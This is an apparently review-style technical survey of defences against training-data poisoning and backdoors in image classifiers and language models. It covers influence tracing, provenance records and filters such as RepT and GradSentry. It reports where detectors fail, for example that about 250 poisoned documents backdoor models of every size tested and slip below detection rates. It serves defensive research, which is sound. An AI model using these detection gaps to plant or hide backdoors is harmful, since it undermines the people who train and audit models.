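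Changing the label and changing the image are both useful. Changing only the label gave a TPR of 97.5% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but precision fell to 4.0%. Changing only the image gave a higher precision of 14.4%, but the TPR fell to 68.9%.

On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only about 97 of the 500 images poisoned by Witches' Brew, yet removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 403 poisoned images that the method had missed, the attack succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of this attack's effect. That is plausible, but the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped the attack by resembling the test input. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would show whether that is enough to stop the attack.

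They also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a failed test input. This worked well for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100, with a TPR of 84.0%, but on CIFAR-10 the TPR was 8.4% and the attack still succeeded. They attribute this to poisoned samples depending less on one another than the failed prediction depends on all of them together. This counts against the main assumption of the influence graph. However, the assumption may hold better for backdoors, where the poisoned samples share a trigger, than for Witches' Brew, which has none.

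### Testing whole groups

GAS and Δ-Influence still score samples one at a time. Shan and colleagues avoid this because they see poisoning as a group effect, in which each sample's own contribution is small and hard to measure. Their method, also called Poison Forensics, needs the training data, the model and one failed input with its wrong label. It starts with the whole training set under suspicion and clears it group by group:

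1. Cluster the remaining samples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Use a fast unlearning procedure to check whether the wrong prediction depends on each cluster.
3. Discard the clusters that it doesn't depend on, since they are innocent.
4. Repeat until only the samples responsible for the failure are left.

Each check only has to give a yes or a no, which is much easier than scoring every sample. But the result depends on the clustering. If it split 50 redundant poisoned images evenly between two clusters, the failure might persist after removing either one, and the method could wrongly judge both clean. Clustering samples by their effect on the parameters makes such a split less likely, since poisoned samples tend to change the model in the same way.

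Shan and colleagues tested the method on three dirty-label backdoors and three clean-label attacks, using image and malware classifiers. They report a precision of over 98.4% and a true positive rate of 96.8%. They also adapted four existing defences for tracing, including Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse. Some of these worked on simple attacks, but all four failed on stronger ones.

The tracing study prioritizes precision because tracing can lead to an accusation. At 98.4% precision, about one in 60 flagged samples is clean, compared with more than four in five for Δ-Influence in the BadNets test on CIFAR-10. The gap is large enough to matter even though the figures come from different experiments.

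*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that both Poison Forensics and GAS perform worse when the training data is unbalanced. Many real datasets are unbalanced, unlike CIFAR-10, so tracing may be less reliable on them.

### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues deal with redundancy by measuring influence on smaller datasets, in which each poisoned sample matters more. They define a sample's average marginal effect as

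$$\mathrm{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\,U(S \cup \{z_i\}) - U(S)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the training data without $z_i$, and $U(S)$ is the probability that a model trained on $S$ gives to the wrong label.

The attack that needs 20 of its 50 poisoned images shows why this helps. A poisoned image changes the outcome only if the subset contains exactly 19 of the other 49. When each image has a 40% chance of inclusion, this happens about 11% of the time, so every poisoned image has an average effect of about 0.11 and every clean image has none. In the full dataset, the effect was zero for both.

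The rate of inclusion matters a lot. At 20%, a subset contains exactly 19 of the others only about 0.1% of the time, and at 80% it almost never does. A defender can't know the best rate in advance, so Lin and colleagues use several, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. When they used only 50% in a test with 50 poisoned images, the TPR was 3.2%, compared with 54.4% for the mixture. (The mixture also had twice as many models to work with.)

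Measuring each sample separately would again take too many models, so the method uses every model to estimate the effects of all the samples at once. It fits a linear regression that uses which samples were in each model's training subset to predict how strongly that model made the mistake. Each sample's coefficient is proportional to its average marginal effect.

There are far fewer models than samples, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, can still find one if only a few samples matter. It needs a number of models proportional to $k \log N$, where $k$ is the number of influential samples.

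To limit false alarms, the method gives each sample a "knockoff", a dummy variable that behaves like a real sample in the regression but was never used in training. A sample counts as responsible only if its coefficient clearly exceeds the coefficients that knockoffs get by chance. With 50 poisoned images, this raised precision from 88.3% to 96.9% but lowered the true positive rate from 60.9% to 54.4%.

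Precision was at least 95% in all the main tests, but the method missed many poisoned images on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | How the models were trained | Number of models | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | From scratch | About 12,500 | 54.4% | 96.9% |
| 50 | Fine-tuned | About 18,700 | 87.1% | 97.5% |
| 20 | From scratch | About 2,500 | 58.8% | 95.3% |
| 20 | Fine-tuned | About 15,000 | 64.8% | 99.0% |

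Fine-tuning means starting from the model trained on all the data and training it briefly on one subset, which takes 7.9 seconds instead of 108.5. At those speeds, the 12,500 models in the first row would take almost 16 days on one machine and the 18,700 in the second about 41 hours. The defender can use the same models to investigate any number of failures.

A TPR of 54.4% leaves about 23 of the 50 poisoned images in the dataset. Poisoned images are hard to find because they are redundant, and for the same reason the remaining 23 might be enough to keep the backdoor working. It is therefore risky to remove only the flagged images, which are more useful as evidence of who or what caused a failure.

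The method can also tell attacks apart. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned images, and traced failures caused by each. At least 96% of the images the method picked belonged to the right attack. SCAn, Tang and colleagues' detector from *Demon in the Variant*, put nearly all the poisoned images into one group, along with many clean ones.

Influence can also be estimated for groups of images. On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues grouped the photographs by the web address they came from, which gave 5,025 sources, five of them poisoned. Using about 740 fine-tuned models, the method found 78.0% of the poisoned sources and flagged no clean ones.

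### Recognising a triggered input

Tracing can't begin until somebody notices the failure and suspects a backdoor. Models often make ordinary mistakes, and a defender who traces one will still get a list of influential samples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use the influence scores themselves to pick out the triggered inputs. For an ordinary input, many training samples have a weak influence, and the GAS scores roughly follow a normal distribution. For a triggered input, the poisoned samples form a separate clump of very high scores. Their procedure, FIT, converts each score $v_i$ into an anomaly score,

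$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \mathrm{median}(v)}{Q},$$

where $Q$ is a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. It then takes the $\kappa$-th highest anomaly score for each test input and ranks the inputs by it. Using the highest score of all would be less reliable, since a single unusual training sample could produce it.

FIT separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly for both the speech and the image backdoor. It is likely to miss attacks with fewer than $\kappa$ poisoned samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect it to work less well when about 10% of the data is poisoned, because the poisoned samples are then too common to count as outliers. Many other detectors work best in that range.

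A defender who has found several triggered inputs can trace them together. With BadNets on Imagenette, the precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49.0% with one failed input to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. Tracing requires the defender to have examined at least one input that contains the trigger. If the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet, the defender has no failure to trace and has to search the training data without one.

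## Do records of where data came from help to find poisoned samples?

Records of where data came from help a defender judge samples in groups and trace who supplied a suspicious one, but they don't show by themselves which samples are poisoned. The best-developed detection method based on these records looks for sources that lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but a backdoor hardly affects that accuracy.

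Researchers use "provenance" in two senses. The first is tracing a wrong prediction back to training samples by computation, as influence methods do, without knowing who supplied the samples. The second is a record of which sensor, account or website a sample came from, when, and who has handled it since. A defender can use this record before the backdoor has caused any failure.

### Judging a whole source at once

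Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, assume that an attacker controls some sources but not all. If one sample from a sensor is poisoned, others from the same sensor probably are too. The defender therefore picks one field in the record, such as the device, the user account or the firmware version, and groups all samples that have the same value for it.

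If the defender also has trusted data $T$, the method takes each group $G_i$ in the untrusted data $D$ and trains one model with the group and one without it. It drops the group if

$$A(D \setminus G_i,\; T) > A(D,\; T),$$

where $A(X, Y)$ is the accuracy on $Y$ of a model trained on $X$. A dropped group stays out while the method checks the others.

Testing all the samples from a source as a group makes poisoning easier to detect than testing them one at a time, because many poisoned samples together do more visible damage. It also takes about one training run per source instead of one per sample. For 50,000 samples from 50 devices, the defender needs roughly 50 runs instead of 50,000.

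A defender without trusted data has to evaluate the models on data that may itself be poisoned. The second variant splits every group at random into a training half and an evaluation half, which gives a training set $X$ and an evaluation set $E$. To judge a group, it removes that group's samples from the evaluation set as well:

$$A(X \setminus X_i,\; E \setminus E_i) > A(X,\; E \setminus E_i)$$

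Baracaldo and colleagues used a small simulation to show why a poisoned source needs to be removed from the evaluation set as well as the training set. Removing it from only the training set lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the improved model no longer reproduced the false labels in the evaluation set. Removing it from both raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. Without records, the defender wouldn't know which evaluation samples to leave out.

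### Tests on simulated devices

The experiments used attacks that lower overall accuracy against support vector machines, which are simple classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. In the simulation, compromised devices sent only poisoned samples and honest ones sent none, so grouping samples by source separated the poisoned ones perfectly. Real sources are likely to be more mixed.

In the first test, with 200 poisoned samples and two of twelve devices compromised, the attack cost about 20 points of accuracy. The method needed at least 120 trusted samples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to a model trained without poison. The comparison method was Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tests single samples. These are the accuracies when each device contributed 50 samples:

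| Devices compromised | Trained without poison | No defence | RONI | Grouping by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing, so the gains in the middle rows are large. But at 10% the method did worse than no defence, probably because it treats any gain in accuracy, however small, as a sign of poison, and leaving out an honest source can produce a small gain by chance.

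The results for heavily compromised data are also inconsistent. In the test with 100 samples per device, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised, according to the paper's text. But with 50 samples per device, the table above shows a gain of 33 points at the same level of compromise.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018) account for accuracy gains that arise by chance. They leave out a group's worth of trusted data 20 times and measure how much accuracy changes each time. They then drop a real group only if the gain from removing it is more than one standard deviation above the average change in those trials. This threshold is fairly loose, since about 16% of honest sources would still exceed it if the chance changes follow a normal distribution. With this test and 300 trusted samples,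 the method improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

The variant without trusted data was tested on a much smaller scale, using handwritten 4s and 0s with five runs per setting. It helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned but made no difference at 25%, although the paper's discussion of related work says it still helps at that level.

In this variant, one compromised source can also hide another from the method. In one simulation, leaving out the first of two compromised sources lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so that source looked uncompromised. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking every cleared source whenever the method flags another one. For $k$ sources, this raises the number of training runs from about $k$ to about $k^2$, and it only works if the first pass flags at least one of the two compromised sources.

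### Would the method notice a backdoor?

Records of where data came from probably won't help a method find backdoored samples if it drops only the sources that lower accuracy, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact. If all 250 poisoned plane images in the experiments by Tran and colleagues came from one account, a model trained without that account would be about as accurate as before, so there would be no reason to drop it. Noise would also hide a very small effect, because with 300 trusted images and a true accuracy of 93%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

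The variant without trusted data could even favour the attacker. If two accounts each supplied half of the planes, a model trained without the first account might learn the backdoor less well. It would then label fewer of the second account's planes "bird", their false label. The method would count this as a loss of accuracy and rate the first account as useful.

Baracaldo also co-wrote the Activation Clustering paper, in which Chen and colleagues concede that the 2017 method does not apply to backdoors because the defender has no triggered data on which to measure the harm. They also call it infeasible for deep networks because it needs so much retraining. That seems too harsh when there are few data sources, since the amount of retraining depends on the number of sources.

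Grouping by source could still work with a different measure. A defender who has seen one triggered failure can measure how strongly each source supports the wrong prediction, as Lin and colleagues did with random subsets of ImageNet's web sources. A defender who hasn't seen a failure could borrow a test from Activation Clustering by training a model without one source and checking how often it disagrees with that source's labels. If the source contained mislabeled, poisoned planes, the model would call many of them "plane". This should expose a source that contributes a lot of dirty-label poison, but not a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct. None of these papers tests the combination.

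Any such method also needs records that identify who controls a source. A web address doesn't do this reliably, because control of it can change after a dataset lists it. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an outsider could have controlled about 40,000 images (0.01%) in LAION-400M, a public image collection.

### Signed and hashed records

Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the records. Cryptography can provide much of this protection. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe VAMP, a Microsoft system that protects datasets, training software and finished models in the same way:

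1. The creator of a dataset computes its hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. If anyone changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches.
2. The creator puts the hash into a manifest, a small file that describes the dataset, and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links the key to a person or organisation.
3. The system can also enter the manifest in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, which preserves the order in which people published things.
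4. Before training, the developer verifies the signature, computes the hash again and compares the two.

Manifests can refer to earlier manifests, so a developer can trace a fine-tuned model back to the original model and both datasets. For large files, VAMP hashes one chunk at a time. Checking every training batch separately requires hashes for each batch size the developer might use.

Stokes and colleagues contrast this with statistical detectors, which have false positives and false negatives. The contrast is fair for changes made after signing, whether by an insider or by someone who intercepts the data in transit. But the paper's title implies broader protection. If a contributor adds the grey pixel and the label "bird" before the creator signs the dataset, every later check passes.

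The same limit applies to C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin and editing history of media files. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to training data. A single signed record can cover a dataset stored in one file, while a dataset of many images gets a top-level record that lists each file and its hash. Most dataset formats cannot hold such a record, so it can go in a separate file. The guidance also recommends records for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, and for intermediate versions of a model.

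These records establish that the data matches what somebody signed. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, deliberately leaves open whether the information in a record is good or bad. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives an example from media, where a record can have a valid signature and still falsely state that a person made an AI-generated image. The protection against changes also has gaps because, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard lets a file exclude some of its bits from the check, and changes to those bits go unnoticed.

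Signed records are still worth having. Once a detector has flagged some samples, the defender can use reliable records to find out who supplied them and what else came from the same source. The US National Security Agency recommended digital signatures and provenance tracking in 2025 guidance on AI data. *Atlas* (2025) builds similar records into the training system, so that the system creates them at each processing step instead of afterwards.

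### Checking that training used the declared data

A signed dataset gives no protection if the person who trains the model secretly uses different data. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a check for trainers who declare a clean batch but train on a poisoned one. Most detectors assume a weaker attacker, who only contributes data.

The trainer gives the auditor the updated model and the full recipe for one training step, including the batch, the optimiser settings and the random seed. The auditor starts from the same earlier version of the model, $W_t$, and repeats the step, but updates only the last layers. The auditor accepts the step if the two results for those layers are nearly identical:

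$$\big\| W^{(r)}_{t+1,\,\text{auditor}} - W^{(r)}_{t+1,\,\text{trainer}} \big\|_2 < \epsilon$$

Here $W^{(r)}$ is the parameters of the last layers, and the threshold $\epsilon$ comes from the differences between repeated honest runs. Freezing the early layers causes no harm within a single step, because both parties compute their gradients at $W_t$. It does cause harm over several steps, because the trainer's early layers change and the auditor's don't. Seddik and colleagues found that detection did get worse when they checked more than one step at a time.

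They tested the method while fine-tuning four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With 10% of a batch poisoned, one of their two backdoors reached an ASR of 16% to 56%, depending on the model. At that poisoning rate, checking only the final layer, which scores the possible next words, revealed a clear deviation for most models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the deviation appeared only when half the batch was poisoned, but checking a few more layers revealed it at a lower rate. The check was up to three times as fast as a training step. It also exposed trainers who secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps. The published results are distances between models, so they don't give a TPR or an FPR.

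To save time, an auditor can check a random sample of steps. If the auditor checks a tenth of the steps and recognises every false one among them, a trainer who cheats on 30 steps would be caught about 96% of the time, but one who cheats on a single step only 10% of the time. The auditor and the trainer also need identical hardware, and the method is poorly suited to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the final layers unchanged.

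Proof-of-Training-Steps doesn't detect poisoned samples in the declared data. If an outside contributor poisoned a declared batch and the trainer used it honestly, the auditor's result matches the trainer's and the auditor accepts the step. The auditor learns exactly which data went into the model but still has to check that data for poisoned samples by other means.

### Starting from a few verified samples

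A record can also show that someone has inspected a sample and found it clean or poisoned. ASSET and Confusion Training use only the samples found clean. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, uses both kinds. For CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 images, with two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

A network trained on so few images would simply memorise them, so SAGE trains its network on CIFAR-100 instead, with the aim of giving images from the same class similar representations. It then compares every suspect image $i$ with each verified image $j$ and computes a weighted average:

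$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two representations, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned verified image and 0 for a clean one. The network learns $\tau$, which controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the image if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5. Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, SAGE removes a suspect image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned pair than to the clean images.

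Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks that target a single test image and use no trigger. On CIFAR-10, it found on average 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 0.6% to 1.0%, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half of the poisoned images.

Backdoors were harder. These are the attack success rates for four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each at a poison ratio of 1%:

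| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE, which clusters samples by their activations in all of a network's layers, had the lowest ASR but left the models with a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. So SAGE offers the best compromise on the three Wicked attacks, though each backdoor still worked on more than a quarter of triggered images. Han and colleagues don't give the TPR for these four attacks.

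SAGE works much worse when its clean examples are picked at random instead of evenly from all classes. With random picks, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of about 200, and it needed around five poisoned examples instead of two to find most of the poison.

The two poisoned examples may be the hardest to get. At a poison ratio of 1%, an expert who inspects random images without making mistakes would need to look at about 200 to find two. At the 0.05% ratio used in the original Narcissus tests, the expert would need to look at about 4,000. But the human checkers that Zeng and colleagues tested missed most clean-label poison. Records of origin could shorten the search, because after finding one poisoned image, the expert could check other images from the same source.

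## Do these methods work on language models?

Some of these methods work when a developer fine-tunes a language model on a small dataset. In tests of this setting, recent detectors have found nearly all the poisoned samples. None of those tests covers pretraining, the much longer first stage of training, where poisoned documents can be thousands of times rarer.

### What is different

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In pretraining it learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning it learns from a much smaller set of prompts with suitable responses.

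An image classifier chooses among ten or a hundred labels, while a language model's response is a string of tokens, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* that this difference makes most existing defences impractical, because they rely on a classifier's short list of outputs. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SCR all look for outliers within a class, but free text has no classes. Confusion Training needs a set of labels to draw wrong ones from. The loss is also less informative because it is usually averaged over all the tokens in a response, so a few altered words in a long answer may hardly change it.

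Loss trajectories are hard to get in pretraining because a developer usually trains on each document only about once, which yields a single loss value per document. The defender could save copies of the model during training and compute the loss of every document on each copy. For each copy, this takes about a third as much compute as training on the documents, since it skips the gradient. Getting thirty values per document, as many as BaDLoss uses on CIFAR-10, would therefore take about ten times as much compute as pretraining.

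Model size mainly affects influence estimates. With seven billion parameters, the full gradient of a single sample has seven billion entries.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share.

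The study trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. It also trained separate versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. It ran each of these eight set-ups three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500, scattered at random through the data, for 72 models in total.

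The attack was a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model write incoherent text when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100 documents.

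The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. If a detector examines the training data in pieces of that length, it faces these numbers:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison ratio with 250 documents | Clean pieces flagged at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833,000 |
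| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,550,000 |

The lowest poison ratio in the image tests, 0.05%, is about 300 times the 0.00016% in the last row. At 0.00016%, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures would require the clean and poisoned means to be about 1,900$\sigma$ apart, compared with 35$\sigma$ at 0.5%. In ASSET's basic version, the push that separates poison from clean data would be about 1/300 as strong as at 0.05%.

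A defender who only wants a clean model can tolerate discarding 1% of the training text, and the detector might not have to find all the poison. Since 100 poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, catching 150 of the 250 (a TPR of 60%) would probably have stopped it. But an attacker who supplies 1,000 documents raises the required TPR to 90%, and the poison ratio is still below 0.001%.

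Investigating an attack is much harder. In the last row, the FPR would have to be about 0.00016% for half of the flagged pieces to be poisoned. Tests on CIFAR-10 can't measure a rate that low, because a single false positive among 50,000 images is a rate of 0.002%.

Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and used a second type of backdoor. In that setting, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

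The pattern also held when the poison was in the fine-tuning data. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate. Researchers have tested detectors on fine-tuning data, where poison ratios are still much higher than in pretraining because the datasets are much smaller.

### Tracing a failure to fine-tuning data

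In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence estimates on two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They planted one, three or five different triggers in the fine-tuning data. For each triggered response, they checked whether the most influential training sample had the same trigger.

One of their estimates, DataInf, approximates the inverse Hessian. Another leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients, much as TracIn does. They compared these with plain representation similarity, which picks the training sample whose internal representation is closest to that of the failed example. This is how often the top-ranked sample had the right trigger:

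| Model | Method | 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | DataInf | 73.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 2 | Gradient product | 72.0% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2 | Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | DataInf | 79.0% | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| Mistral | Gradient product | 82.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Mistral | Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

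If the triggers were equally common, picking a poisoned sample at random would be right 33% of the time with three triggers and 20% with five. Several of the influence scores are no better than that.

A defender doesn't need to match the trigger to remove poison, but influence estimates also did badly at telling harmful examples from harmless ones. In a test without triggers, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. On Llama 2, the example with the highest influence was harmful at most 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from a random pick. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time.

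However, of the 20 samples that similarity ranked highest, only 51.3% were harmful on Llama 2 and 16.1% on Mistral. In the trigger tests, the equivalent figures were between 88.9% and 99.9%.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence estimates fail. The first concerns the Hessian $H$, which methods have to stabilise by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. In a large fine-tuned model, they argue, $H$ has a very low rank, so

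$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

and the influence function reduces to the gradient product. This isn't a full explanation, because the approximation breaks down in the few directions where the loss curves steeply, and those may matter most. But it fits the results for LiSSA, another method that uses the Hessian, whose scores were mostly the same as those for the gradient product.

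They also found that the accuracy of the estimates fluctuates during fine-tuning, so it is unclear when the model has converged enough to use them.

Their third reason is that a change in the parameters may not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data undid its safety training. This argument is weak because influence functions depend on the direction of a change as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, as expected if the two changes were roughly at right angles.

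### Representation gradient tracing

The same group then developed a tracing method that keeps the representation and adds a small part of the gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, call it representation gradient tracing, or RepT. Instead of asking how training on a sample would change the model's parameters, it asks how the model's internal representation would have to change to produce the sample's response. It works in four steps:

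1. Choose a layer of the network. RepT compares neighbouring layers on a small set of examples and picks the point where their representations differ most. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one.
2. For every training sample, record the representation $H_{\text{last}}$ at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient $g_{\text{first}}$ of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response.
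3. Join the two into one list of numbers, $h(z) = [H_{\text{last}}(z),\, g_{\text{first}}(z)]$.
4. Do the same for the failed example, and rank the training samples by cosine similarity:

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \cos\big(h(z_i),\, h(z_{\text{te}})\big)$$

The representation at the end of the prompt summarises everything before it, including any trigger. The gradient adds information about the response. Two samples score high if the model represents their prompts similarly and would need a similar correction to produce the start of their responses.

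In the backdoor test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 instructions, 250 of them poisoned with a single trigger. They then ranked the training data for each triggered failure. This is the share of the 250 top-ranked samples that were poisoned, which is also the TPR because there were 250 to find:

| Model | RepT | LESS | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 99.8% | 7.2% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
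| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 99.7% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

A random ranking would score 5%, so the three methods that use parameter gradients found almost nothing. LESS failed even though, like GAS, it ignores gradient length.

Parameter gradients did better on other tasks. When the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples without a trigger, 90% to 98% of the ten samples LESS ranked highest were harmful. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor test is harder because its clean and poisoned samples are so similar. They also found that short responses tend to have gradients with larger norms, which distorts any ranking by gradient product.

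RepT is also fast. On Llama 2 it took 22 minutes to trace harmful examples, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. On a version with 70 billion parameters it took about five hours, and 98.5% of its 100 top-ranked samples were harmful.

It is unclear how much the gradient helps RepT find backdoors. Representation similarity alone was nearly perfect in Li and colleagues' earlier trigger tests, but it isn't among the six methods in their main comparison. They show that combining the representation and gradient works better than using either alone, but only for harmful examples without a trigger. They also tested only one kind of backdoor. RepT uses only the first token of the response, so it might do worse on backdoors that affect only a later part.

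Broader comparisons also suggest not relying on one method. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method was best at every task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method can give an incomplete picture of which data mattered, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

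### Filtering before any failure

A defender who has not seen the model fail could average each training sample's influence over ordinary inputs. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter that does this for models that summarise text. It averages influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-scoring samples to a second filter, which checks their meaning. This suits poison that biases summaries in general, but perhaps not a backdoor, which hardly changes the model's output on clean inputs.

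GraCeFul, the method of Wu and colleagues, compares the training samples with one another instead. It runs before fine-tuning and uses only the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's final representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Compute this gradient separately for each sample. It is a table with one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension of the representation.
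2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64 of them.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Split the samples into two clusters by cosine similarity, and discard the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had found that, in the frequency domain, models learn a backdoor faster than the clean task. But the order of the rows and columns in the gradient has little meaning, so it isn't obvious what a slow wave represents. The transform may only be a convenient way to compress a very large table.

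In tests on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the samples poisoned, GraCeFul found 98% to 100% of the poisoned samples in three datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA. Judging from the published scores, it wrongly flagged almost no clean samples. On one dataset it took 40 minutes, compared with about four hours for fine-tuning.

GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters, so it removes clean data when there is no attack and the wrong cluster when more than half the data is poisoned.

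### One sample at a time

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid both problems by scoring each sample separately. GradSentry uses the same output-layer gradient but measures how many directions it spreads over. It breaks the gradient into components at right angles to one another, whose strengths are the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, and keeps the 16 largest. It then computes their normalised entropy:

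$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} \sigma_l}$$

$\bar{H}$ is close to 0 if a single component dominates, 0.5 if four are equally strong and the rest are zero, and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has to learn both the normal task and the backdoor from a poisoned sample, which spreads the sample's gradient over more directions. GradSentry flags every sample that scores above a threshold, which is set in the valley between the two peaks in the scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

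Zhao and colleagues ran both filters on the same four datasets, using Llama 2 and four attacks at a poison ratio of 10%. They also ran them on clean versions of the data. Their published scores imply the FPRs in the fourth column:

| Dataset | GraCeFul TPR | GradSentry TPR | GradSentry FPR | Clean dataset flagged by GraCeFul | Clean dataset flagged by GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 8–10% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
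| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | Below 0.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 0.1% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 100% | 0.5–0.6% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GradSentry's TPR was also 100% at every poison ratio from 1% to 90% and in a test against an attacker who knew the method and tried to dilute the trace. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Finding the last few poisoned samples made no visible difference to the retrained models. GraCeFul left about 40 of the 340 poisoned samples in WebQA, yet the ASR was 0% with both filters. (Both studies count only exact matches with the attacker's expected output, so their ASRs are lower bounds.)

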